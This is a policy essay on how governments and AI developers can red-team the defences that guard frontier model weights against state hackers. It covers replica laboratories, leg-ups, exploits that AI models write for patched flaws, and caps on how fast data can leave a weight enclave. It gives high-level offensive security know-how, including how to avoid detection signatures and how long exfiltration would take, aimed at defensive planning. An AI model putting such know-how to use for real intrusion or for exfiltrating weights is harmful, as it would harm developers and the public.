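Instead of relying on failed attacks, a developer might try to prove mathematically that parts of its system are secure. *The HACMS program* describes how the researcher John Regehr tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. By 2011 he had found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its assumptions about the hardware. Six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong code from the part it did cover. A proof is much stronger evidence than a failed attack, but neither rules out attacks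 on whatever it didn't cover.

### The proposal for red-team specifications

A developer that doesn't want to wait for the NSA can hire a commercial team. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes specifications for the most demanding commercial and government tests. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. They ranked this proposal second among the paper's priorities for cost-effectiveness, though it did not make their top ten for importance.

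Gekker and colleagues think commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though doing so is often expensive. They think no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Companies also tend to give their testers too few resources, forbid some kinds of attack, or have nothing that forces them to fix the flaws. A weak test can give these companies a false sense of security, as DOT&E feared it would for military commanders.

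A specification would set the test's budget and duration, the years of expert work it requires, the access the team starts with and how complex its malware may be. It would permit aggressive methods, including real or simulated human intelligence operations. It could also require a retest and set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones. For tests at the OC5 level, the company would give the team extra access to make up for some of the capabilities it lacks.

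The specification should also cover what to do about weaknesses that testers notice but can't exploit. In a restricted test these may be the most important findings, since a foreign service may have the tool that the testers lacked.

Such a document would make it harder for a company to buy a two-week test and describe it as elite, but it wouldn't supply any secret tools. Gekker and colleagues also argue that government-led tests based on real intelligence can be better than commercial ones, and that continuous testing may be better than occasional exercises. They cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site.

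Three of the paper's twelve authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to frontier developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own shares. They disclose all this and acknowledge that the recommendation could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

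The claim that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5 is more credible because some of the people making it sell such services. But commercial firms could still sell OC5-level tests if a specification lets them make up for the gap with extra access. The paper isn't independent support for Nevo's programme, because he is one of its two senior authors.

### The flaws most attackers use

Supporters of restricted tests can reply that most attackers have no secret tools either. RAND judged that only eight of its 38 attack vectors were likely to be feasible for OC4 or OC5 attackers but not for weaker ones. No intelligence service is known to have been behind the researchers who got into OpenAI in 2026 or the criminals who got into Fireworks AI.

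The four-route example supports this reply. For a criminal gang that can attack only over the network, the repair cuts the chance of success by five-sixths, from 30% to 5%. The same repair cuts the foreign service's chance only from 82% to 76%.

Repairs of this kind also force a state to risk more to carry out a theft. The GRU guessed employees' passwords in Washington because that still worked. Once a developer has closed the easy routes, a foreign service has to risk a secret exploit or a recruited employee. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, it should do so only if the stakes are high enough, and unfortunately they may well be for the weights of a frontier model.

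This is a good argument for running restricted tests, but it doesn't make a failed one better evidence about OC5.

### What to put in the test report

A company would impress its directors, investors and customers by saying "The NSA attacked us for three months and did not get our weights", but the statement would mislead them if the NSA had not used its zero-days and implants. Both sides have reasons to keep the wording vague, since the company wants a good result and the agency would rather not discuss what it withheld.

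When a medical trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Readers of a red-team report need the same kind of information, and they also need to know what kind of attacker the test was supposed to represent. Work in other areas of security often leaves out the attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of schemes that derive encryption keys from biological data, rates none of 24 security claims as fully supported, and a missing attacker model is one of the recurring reasons.

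The table shows what an honest report might state about an imaginary test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods excluded | Secret exploits, hardware implants, entry to buildings, approaches to staff |
| Time | Eight people for 11 weeks |
| Access at the start | One ordinary employee's login, no source code |
| Attacker class covered | OC3, over the network only |
| Furthest point reached | The research network, but not the servers that hold the weights |
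| What stopped the team | It found a possible flaw in the login system and had no exploit for it |
| Who knew about the test | Three executives, none of the defenders |

The entry on what stopped the team may change what the result means. If an alarm went off and the defenders removed the testers, the company can take some credit. In this example the testers stopped because they lacked an exploit, so the company should assume that a state would have got further.

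The list of excluded methods could give away a secret. If the agency attacked everything except one brand of network switch, a reader might guess that it had an exploit for that brand. The agency can avoid this by excluding whole categories of attack, taken from a public list such as RAND's 38 vectors, and by choosing them before it looks at the company's equipment. The company then can't tell whether the agency has a tool in a given category, but it should assume that some foreign service does.

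Even a complete list covers only known methods, and RAND assumes there are others that security experts haven't discovered. Gekker and colleagues recommend admitting such limits instead of pretending to assess what nobody can yet measure. The report should also be dated, since the company's network will have changed within weeks.

A fair summary of the imaginary test would be that eight people, working over the network for 11 weeks from an ordinary login, did not reach the weights. A company may not want to advertise that, but an official who hears only that the NSA failed to get in should ask which methods the agency left out.

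## Can secret tools be used on replicas in a government laboratory?

An agency that won't take its best exploits into a developer's network might still use them on a copy of it. The developer would send a government laboratory the same models of server, network equipment and accelerator (the chip that does an AI model's calculations) that it uses. It would also send the firmware, images of the installed software and a record of the settings, with a dummy file in place of the weights. Staff with security clearances would assemble the copy in a closed facility and attack it with classified tools. The developer would then learn what it has to change, but not how the attackers got in.

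A closed laboratory removes most of the ways a tool can be exposed during a live test. The logs stay in the building, no antivirus program can upload a sample to its vendor, and a foreign intelligence service inside the developer's network cannot observe the test. Hardware implants also become much easier to try, since the laboratory keeps the machine and no training run depends on it.

Suppose that, in the worked example based on Axelrod and Iliev's model, a laboratory test adds only one percentage point to the yearly risk of losing a long-lived tool. The agency should then agree to any test worth more than about 0.01, on a scale where its most valuable possible operation is worth 1. The example valued a test on the real network at 0.2, so a replica can be a much poorer test and still be worth attacking.

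### The National Cyber Range

The Pentagon already has a place for such work, the National Cyber Range. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, transferred the range to the Pentagon's testing office in October 2012. By then the range had run seven large experiments in a trial year and could imitate both commercial and military networks, according to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012).

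The range could run four separate tests at once at different classification levels, up to Top Secret intelligence that only named people may see. Its official page, *National Cyber Range*, adds that testers could use malware without restriction, because staff sanitised the equipment before reusing it. The range has since grown into several linked sites. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists improving "the effectiveness of our offensive capabilities" among the sites' purposes, so somebody presumably brings attack tools there, though the Center doesn't say how secret they are.

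Wiping the machines may not be enough after a test of firmware tools. The Equation Group's hard-drive implants survived a complete wipe of the disk, so a laboratory that used something similar might have to destroy the affected parts. That would be expensive with AI accelerators, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

### The Aurora generator test

A laboratory can also attack real machinery that no owner would put at risk. In March 2007 researchers at the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory connected a large diesel generator to the laboratory's own power grid. They used a computer attack to open and close the generator's circuit breakers out of step with the grid. The generator shook violently, began to smoke and failed. The test, called Aurora, mattered to power companies elsewhere because the attack exploited the physics of generators and grids, which is much the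 same everywhere.

Details of Aurora later became public. CNN broadcast the video that September, leaving out some information at the government's request. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released more than 800 pages about the test in response to a request for documents on an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

### Did Mythos attack a replica?

In 2026, American intelligence agencies tested their own classified systems with Anthropic's Mythos model and, according to some accounts, used a replica. The public evidence for this is poor, and the accounts differ on what Mythos achieved.

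Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was arguing for mandatory tests of frontier models, and his account was second-hand, attributed to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Shashank Joshi, who quoted the remark in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", as Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports.

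An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest version, which NDTV carried. The official said Mythos had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Neither Warner nor the official mentioned a replica. *When AI Becomes the Red Team*, by Kiteworks, a company that sells data-security software, states as fact that the test used one. A blog post, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, calls this the "credible reading" without citing a source. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) says that the agencies ran Mythos against "their own classified environments", which could mean live networks or copies. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA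 Classified Systems During Test* is probably right that public reporting hasn't settled the question.

If the agencies did use a replica, they can already build convincing copies of complicated networks. But they were using a private company's tool on government networks, so the main secrets at risk were the networks' weaknesses. In a test of an AI developer, the government would use its own secret tool on a network supplied by the company.

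### Proposals for AI developers

Nevo wants the cybersecurity agency CISA or the Commerce Department's CAISI to maintain testbeds for AI hardware, where specialists would try to break into the equipment and measure its unintended emissions. He doesn't suggest using classified tools on these testbeds, and he proposes zero-day attacks only in his live exercises. Neither CISA nor CAISI is an intelligence agency, so the NSA would have to lend them its tools or send its own staff.

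Nevo also proposes small pilot data centres, run by the Pentagon or the Department of Energy, that would test individual parts of SL5 while doing sensitive work for government clients. They would be more realistic than an idle copy because they'd have real users and staff. The government could attack them without asking a company's permission, though it might interrupt its own work. But they would run only finished models, so attacking them wouldn't show how well their defences hold up during large-scale training.

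In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are more concerned with secret changes to a model than with theft. They propose two kinds of exercise. In one, intelligence teams would try to get into developers' training data, computing clusters and development systems. In the other, private firms that specialise in attacks on machine learning would start with some access and try to sabotage a model or give it a hidden loyalty.

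Banerjee and Aarne propose that the private firms work on replica training systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. However, they are "not confident" that a copy is realistic enough. They don't propose replicas for the intelligence teams, whose tools most need the protection of a closed laboratory.

One of their ideas would suit such a laboratory well. The attackers begin with full access to the network and full knowledge of its defences, then lose some of that in each round until the defenders can detect and block the attack. This shows the least protection that works. Every round on a live network would expose the tool again, but testers in a laboratory can reset their copy of the network and repeat the attack as often as they like.

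### What a copy shows well

A replica is most useful for equipment that behaves the same way wherever it is installed. The table lists five parts a laboratory could copy. A hypervisor is the software that keeps several users' programs apart on one machine. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the weight enclave is a part of the network with extra isolation, where machines work directly with the weights.

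| Part | What an attack on a copy could show |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | Whether someone holding the chip can read the weights in its memory |
| Firmware | Whether a hidden change survives a restart and an inspection |
| Hypervisor | Whether a program can break out and reach its neighbours |
| Network encryptors | Whether an outsider can read traffic between two sites, or get in through the device |
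| Weight enclave | Whether any route out can carry the dummy file |

Accelerators are a good place to start because the government could test one chip and learn something about every developer that buys it. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short of SL5. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and the makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. A laboratory with secret equipment could find out how much these gaps would help a thief.

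The weight enclave should be fairly easy to copy accurately, because it contains as little software as possible and allows only code that the company has tested and signed to run. The encryptors are also simple to set up, and the government could use them to find out whether even several in a row can protect a long-distance link against a top state attacker, a question the draft leaves open. NSA specialists could attack such a link inside one building without touching the company's real traffic.

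### What it leaves out

A replica has no employees whom an attacker could trick or recruit. It also depends on the developer's records, which may be wrong. For example, a laboratory that copied the Washington organisation's network from the organisation's own description would have built a separate guest Wi-Fi and left out the machine through which the Russian hackers got back in.

Small differences also add up. If an attack depends on 100 settings, and each has a 1% chance of having changed since the developer recorded it, the copy has only about a 37% chance of matching on all of them. The developer could reduce this problem by pulling working machines out of service at random, removing the weights, and sending those instead of new machines.

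The laboratory would also learn more about suppliers from working machines. A foreign intelligence service may have tampered with a particular shipment, or bribed the contractor who installed it, and testing a new server from the same factory wouldn't reveal this. Even with a machine from the developer's own racks, the laboratory would learn little about the cloud company that manages the building or the outside firm whose staff can log in to make repairs.

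The developer's monitoring is harder to copy. In a real data centre, thousands of jobs start, crash and restart every day, and an intruder can hide among them. He stands out on a quiet replica, so the alarms may look better than they are. A replica can also make an attack look easier than it is. An antenna may pick up a chip's emissions easily in an empty laboratory but lose them among thousands of similar chips. *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow* (Urias, Stout and colleagues) describes computer networks as "extremely non-deterministic, complex systems", which is a good reason to doubt that a copy will behave like the original under load.

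The laboratory could link its replica to the developer's live monitoring, so that the real defenders would see the attack. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2015) called for more research on joining the Pentagon's live and virtual exercises in this way. But the link would also send traces of the secret tool back to the developer, which the laboratory was supposed to prevent.

### How a repair gives the flaw away

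The laboratory still has to give the developer some instructions, and an oddly specific one can reveal the flaw. If the laboratory says to turn off one rarely used feature in a network card's firmware, the developer's engineers will guess that the feature is dangerous, and so will anyone who reads their email. A live test that ends in repairs has the same problem, but in that case the agency expects to lose some secrecy.

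This can undo the laboratory's main advantage. If the list of repairs raises the risk of losing the tool by 20 percentage points instead of one, the threshold in the worked example rises from about 0.01 to about 0.23, so the agency should refuse even a test worth 0.2.

The timing of a fix can also point to the flaw. If a developer sends its equipment to the laboratory in March and replaces all its encryptors in May, an observer can infer that the laboratory found a weakness in them. The laboratory could hold its findings for a routine update of the security rules, but the developer would stay exposed in the meantime. Outsiders can learn something even from a general conclusion. Foreign services could learn from Warner's remark that weaknesses in American classified systems might be quick to find, although it named no flaw.

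A government agency has nevertheless kept an attack secret while the defence against it was public. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, a cipher that became an American government standard. Its designers knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and chose DES's internal tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they didn't explain the choice because doing so would have revealed the method. Anyone could study the tables, but academic researchers didn't publish the method until about 1990. In the meantime, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. An AI developer that receives unexplained requirements from the NSA may be just as suspicious.

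### Bundled fixes

The laboratory can hide one important repair among many others. If it asks for changes to 20 components, a reader can't tell which of them contains the agency's flaw. This would once have been fairly good protection, but AI has made it cheap to check them all. Anthropic put the cost of Mythos's search of OpenBSD at about $20,000, so 20 such searches would cost about $400,000, less than half the budget RAND assumes for one operation by a criminal syndicate. A search might still miss the flaw, and some components would be harder to examine than OpenBSD.

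Sending each company a different list would make the flawed component easier to identify. Suppose developers use the same 200 components, and each company's list names the flawed one plus 19 others chosen at random. Any two lists would share only about three components on average, and three lists would usually share only the flawed one. The laboratory should therefore send every developer the same list, including developers whose equipment it never tested.

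The extra repairs also cost money, because engineers have to make, test and maintain each change. If 19 out of 20 are only camouflage, most of that work is wasted. The laboratory can avoid this waste by filling the list with real weaknesses found by ordinary means, and there will probably be plenty of them.

### Broad redesigns

A broader requirement can make a flaw harmless without mentioning the component that contains it. Thiergart and colleagues propose protecting links between sites with two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, following a published NSA rule. An attacker with a secret exploit for one encryptor still has to get past the other. Since the rule applies to everybody, a company that follows it reveals nothing about which product the NSA can break.

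Their draft also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defence fails. At 10,000 bytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than three years to remove one terabyte. The laboratory could recommend such a limit after breaking the firmware, the hypervisor or the accelerator, and the developer couldn't tell from the recommendation which one it had broken.

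These measures also restrict honest users. The draft would require larger transfers out of the enclave to be made on encrypted disks or similar media, which may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. A developer may reasonably refuse to give up such training over a classified result it can't examine. One of its engineers, with a clearance, could watch the attack and vouch for the result, but she couldn't tell her colleagues what she had seen.

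Hardware changes are also slow. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but new security features in accelerators take years to develop, and customers can only influence the design early. If the laboratory finds a flaw after a developer has installed the chips, the developer may have to choose between replacing them and accepting the flaw. The government would do better to ask chipmakers for prototypes and attack those before developers place their orders.

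## Can retired exploits, captured foreign tools or newly found flaws stand in?

An agency could attack the developer's real network instead of building a copy, using tools it could lose without much harm. These could be exploits for publicly known flaws, malware captured from foreign services, or exploits for flaws that AI models have found for the test.

### Retired exploits

EternalBlue is an obvious retired exploit to try, because anyone has been able to download it since 2017. But Microsoft patched the flaw it exploits that year, so it no longer works against a developer that installs Microsoft's updates. The testers would have to bring the flaw back, for example by running an old version of the software on some of the developer's machines. An academic benchmark that Anthropic describes similarly tests AI models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages,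 by giving each model a version of V8 that still has the flaw.

Running an old version of software on a live network is dangerous, because it has every flaw that its maker has since fixed. It may also lack newer protections, such as Chrome's barrier around the memory where V8 keeps a web page's data, so an exploit that takes over an unprotected version might fail against a current one. The developer's engineers could instead remove one security check from the current software, so that only someone with the testers' key can use the gap.

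Either way, the company has let the testers in, much as it would with a white card. The test can show how soon the defenders notice an intruder and whether the inner layers of security stop him, but not whether the company would have kept a state out.

Even that result may overstate the defenders' ability to detect a secret tool. Security software recognises a well-known tool by its signature, a pattern in its code or network traffic. If EternalBlue sets off an alarm in the first minute, the company learns only that its security vendor can detect an exploit that has been public since 2017.

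An agency can now easily avoid this problem by having an AI model write a new exploit for an old flaw. Anthropic gave its models recent security patches and had them work backwards to an attack. Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos announced in April 2026, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches on its own. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. A newly written exploit has no known signature. It also shares no code with the agency's past operations, so its traces won't match anything in a foreign ministry's old logs.

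New exploits for old flaws also allow a fairer test. The testers can wait until a software maker releases a patch, use it to build an exploit, and attack before the AI developer installs the patch. Nobody has to restore an old version of the software, and the developer can keep the testers out by patching quickly.

### Captured foreign tools

Adversary emulation needs a description of what the adversary does. The usual source is ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. ATT&CK lists known attack techniques by the intruder's goal at each stage, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. It also records which hacking groups have used each technique, mostly from published reports. An emulation plan arranges one group's techniques into an attack that a red team can carry out step by step.

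MITRE published such a plan for APT29, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Both of its scenarios begin when an employee opens a malicious file. In one, the intruders grab documents quickly and then switch to stealthier tools. In the other, they move slowly from the start and eventually control the whole network.

In April 2020 MITRE released the results of testing 21 vendors' security products against this plan. It let the products detect the attack but not block it. None raised an alert at every step, and at some steps products recorded the activity without flagging it as suspicious. A developer can learn a lot from results like these, because each missed step points to a gap it can close.

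Meanwhile, the SVR was using a method that wasn't in MITRE's test plan. It had broken into SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and since March had been hiding a backdoor in the updates SolarWinds sent to its customers. About 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, and the backdoor wasn't publicly reported until December. A company that had passed every step of MITRE's test could still have let the SVR in by installing a routine update. Published reports describe the methods a group was caught using, which may not be its best.

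An agency can make the imitation more exact by using the group's own malware. In November 2018, US Cyber Command began sharing some of the foreign malware it captures by posting it to VirusTotal, a public scanning service that passes samples to security firms. Later samples included tools that the command linked to North Korea and Iran.

These releases are a poor source of test tools, however, because security firms soon update their products to detect the published samples. Cyber Command also chooses which samples to publish, and would presumably hold back any that might reveal how it got them. An unpublished sample would make a better test but could endanger a source. If the foreign service is already inside the developer's network, it may notice someone else using its tool there and realise that the Americans have a copy.

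The agency could reduce this risk by writing new code that behaves like the captured tool. It should probably do so anyway, since the original may try to contact its real owner. Several of the Pentagon's red teams have already imitated foreign malware.

### How many new flaws have AI models found?

AI models can supply zero-days that have never been in an agency's stockpile, and they were already finding a few before 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of an industry group, describes an increase from one flaw found in a common database program in 2024 to roughly 20 found by a Google system by the summer of 2025.

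The number of newly found flaws then grew sharply. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that its model Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and browser. One had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations so that they could fix their software first. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

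The partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that only 33 organisations found these flaws, and that just over 9,300 patches had come out by October.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic is more open about its own searches of open-source software, which it tracks on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629.

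Critics have focused on the last of these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and objected to Anthropic withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a firm that sells data about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's more detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months, and it isn't clear why the two records differ so much. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

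The flaws may also be less serious than they first appear. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities.

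These are good reasons to distrust the headline totals, but they matter less for a red team, which needs only a few flaws that work. In the May figures, outside reviewers agreed with 62% of Mythos's high or critical ratings. If that share holds, a team that checks ten flaws with those ratings can expect about six to be serious. Slow patching doesn't hurt the team either, though it leaves other users of the software at risk.

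### From a flaw to an attack

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker full access, so the best evidence for a red team is whether a model can combine several. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built against common software. One takes over a Linux machine without any action by its user, which should worry AI developers, since most of their servers run Linux. Another starts when a user opens a web page in Chrome on a Mac, then breaks out of the browser and launches the Calculator app. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that, by Anthropic's account, Google recognised 62 separate flaws in the Chrome research and has patched them. Thirteen of them let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain him.

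After breaking in, a team still has to find its way to the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has two "cyber ranges" that simulate attacks with many steps. According to Anthropic, the institute reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since completed one of them, according to Meserole. A simulated network is an easier target than a company with alert defenders, but these results suggest that testers could use AI for much of the attack as well as for finding flaws.

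Attackers are also starting to use AI to find new flaws. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told Congress that Google had caught criminals who used AI to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). This was the only confirmed case Google had seen by June, but she expected that other such exploits were already in use.

### Does this remove the reason to withhold zero-days?

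Flaws found just for the test can mostly stand in for an agency's secret capabilities. The testers search the software that the developer runs, pick a few flaws, write exploits for them and attack. Afterwards they report the flaws to the software's makers. If the agency has already decided to give up a flaw, it has no later use to protect, so the test only has to be worth the effort of the search.

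The agency may find it hard to keep to that decision. A flaw that gets testers into a well-defended AI company would probably get them into a foreign ministry too, so officials who see it may want to keep it secret. They should commit to disclosure before the search begins, or leave the search to someone else. A commercial red team could do it, because Anthropic's programme now has an access tier for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that CISA and the NSA jointly try out AI for red-teaming federal networks. For AI developers, they suggest only that the NSA help to detect threats, but a team that had practised on federal networks could test a developer's defences with the same methods.

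If the testers wait until after the test to disclose a flaw, they also leave other users of the software exposed during the test. By convention, finders publish a flaw about 90 days after discovering it, which is almost exactly the length of one of Nevo's quarters. If the testers instead told the software's maker on the first day, they might have only about two weeks to use the flaw, the average time that Anthropic gives for patching a serious one. The best flaws for a test are therefore in code that the AI developer wrote for itself, because it can fix them immediately and nobody else is at risk.

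Disclosure can also accidentally make an agency's secret tool useless, if the testers find a flaw already in its stockpile. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's ledger, or 23%. Some may be the same flaw reported twice, but if all were flaws that somebody else had also found, the rate would be close to the 21.9% that Herr and colleagues measured for Android. An agency could ask to see the testers' list before disclosure and remove the flaws it already holds, but the testers could then learn what it has from each deletion.

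The choice of AI model matters as well. If the testers attack Anthropic with Claude and run it on Anthropic's servers, the company's staff might see the attack being prepared. If they use a rival's model, the rival might learn about Anthropic's weaknesses. The NSA could avoid both problems by running a model on its own machines. But Anthropic may already have searched its software with the same model, or with a better unreleased one. The testers would then find little, partly because both sides had searched in the same way. A foreign service with different methods might still find flaws that the testers missed.

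A new zero-day doesn't replace the NSA's implants and servers. If the testers build new ones for the test, the developer may catch the testers more easily than it would catch the NSA.

### The three substitutes compared

The last column of the table gives the most that a company could claim after repelling each kind of attack.

| Substitute | Realism | Risk to secrets | Cost | Meaning of a repelled attack |
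|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired exploit | Poor for entry, fair afterwards | Very low if the code is new | Low | Alarms or inner barriers stopped an intruder whom the company had let in |
| Captured foreign tool | Good for one group's past methods | Low if the tool is public, higher if its capture is secret | Moderate, mostly analysts' time | The company can stop what that group did when it was caught |
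| Newly found flaw | Good for attacks through software | Low, unless the agency holds the same flaw | Computing power and weeks of expert work | The company withstood a few real zero-days |

A team can combine all three. It might enter through a new flaw, then imitate APT29's known operations, and use a rebuilt exploit for an old flaw if it gets stuck. The company would face an unfamiliar way in and a realistic opponent, and the agency would risk few of the capabilities it wants to keep.

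Such an attack would still come through software. An AI model can't put an implant in a server on its way to the data centre, rent the office next door or befriend an engineer.

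## Can a capability be described or granted instead of used?

Testers who can't install an implant or recruit an engineer can still find out what would happen if someone else did. The referees treat the step as done, for example by giving the testers the access an implant would have provided, and the attack continues from there. The agency doesn't expose a tool for that step because nobody uses one. Armed forces and financial regulators already run tests this way.

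### White cards and leg-ups

In a military exercise, a control group, often called the white cell, referees between the attackers and the defenders. Its rulings are called white cards. The white cell can use a card to tell the attackers that they now control a certain server, or to tell the defenders that they have lost one. It typically does this when a real attack would be too slow, dangerous or disruptive. It usually records each card in the exercise log, but how carefully varies between exercises.

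European financial tests have stricter rules. Under TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank (ECB), hired testers attack a bank's live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets technical standards for compulsory tests of large banks, insurers and exchanges, and largely copies TIBER-EU. It defines a leg-up as help or information for testers who can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. Running out of time or resources is an acceptable reason. The control team, a small group of the firm's employees who know about the test, grants the leg-up, and the financial authority overseeing the test must agree. The team may give the testers access, such as an account on the internal network, or information, such as how a system works.

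Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers must list the leg-ups they may need before they attack, and state what each one involves, who will grant it, by what date and how to ask for it. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and a team that gets stuck can request the planned help instead of spending the remaining weeks on one obstacle. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by the security firm mnemonic, advises giving the smallest leg-up that will keep the attack moving.

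After the test, the testers record every leg-up in their report and mention its use in the summary for senior managers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also has them state how skilled an attacker had to be. For example, testers who imitated a state may report that an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have succeeded. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) requires a list of leg-ups in the final summary.

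Britain's regulators have run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. To simulate an attack by a malicious insider, the testers and the firm agree on the type of account and its privileges, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. If the firm fixes a flaw that researchers found while preparing the test, the testers may simulate the flaw so that the discovery isn't wasted. They may also stop at a point from which they could have done serious damage. Each side must report the other for manipulating the test. The testers, for instance, must tell the regulator if the firm has warned its defenders or pressed for a less critical report.

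An intelligence agency would have trouble with some of the European rules. An agency with a working exploit it would rather not risk doesn't strictly qualify for a leg-up, because it could advance without one. The ECB also wants testers to give the control team the fingerprints of their files and the addresses of their servers, before the attack if possible. No agency would willingly disclose those details for a secret implant, but an agency could easily comply if it took the granted access and continued with ordinary tools.

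### The nuclear industry's written attacker

White cards and leg-ups still require someone to decide how much help is reasonable. The American nuclear industry bases that decision on a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. The Commission keeps the more specific details secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force with these abilities tests each nuclear power plant, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition. Nobody has to bribe a real employee or blow up a real door, because those abilities are already part of the description.

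The government could write a similar description for AI developers. It might assume that attackers have one unknown flaw in any commercial product the company uses, an implant in one supplier's equipment and one recruited administrator. If the same description applied to every developer, it wouldn't reveal which products the NSA can really break into. It would also give a fixed meaning to "a sufficiently motivated attacker", the phrase that Herley found too elastic to test. Companies would know in advance what they had to withstand, and the agency couldn't add another capability after each failed attack.

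The nuclear precedent doesn't go far enough, however. American rules don't require plant owners to defend against attacks by a foreign enemy of the United States, and treat that defense as the government's job. OC5 attackers work for foreign states, so officials would have to describe a more dangerous attacker than the nuclear rules do. Developers could then reasonably ask the government to share the cost of defending against such an attacker.

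### Getting two terabytes out

Suppose a developer follows the draft SL5 standard and keeps its weights in an enclave within its isolated network. The referees give the testers control of every machine and account on that network outside the enclave, without saying how an attacker would have gained it. The testers must then extract a 2 TB dummy file that stands in for the weights.

Hardware on the enclave's outgoing connection limits traffic to 1 MB per second. Even if the testers can make the enclave send them the file, it takes

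2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

The testers would have to use the whole connection for all that time, and the defenders should notice because the company needs it for its own work. Using only a tenth of it to avoid notice would take about 231 days. During the test, the testers can look for a faster way out, and the company can measure how long its defenders take to notice a connection that is always full.

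If the company decides that 23 days is too short, it would have to lower the cap to about 63 KB per second to make the theft take a year. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a cap, because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the company has in mind. They add that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the results that need to leave the enclave. They suggest ways to shrink those results, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers.

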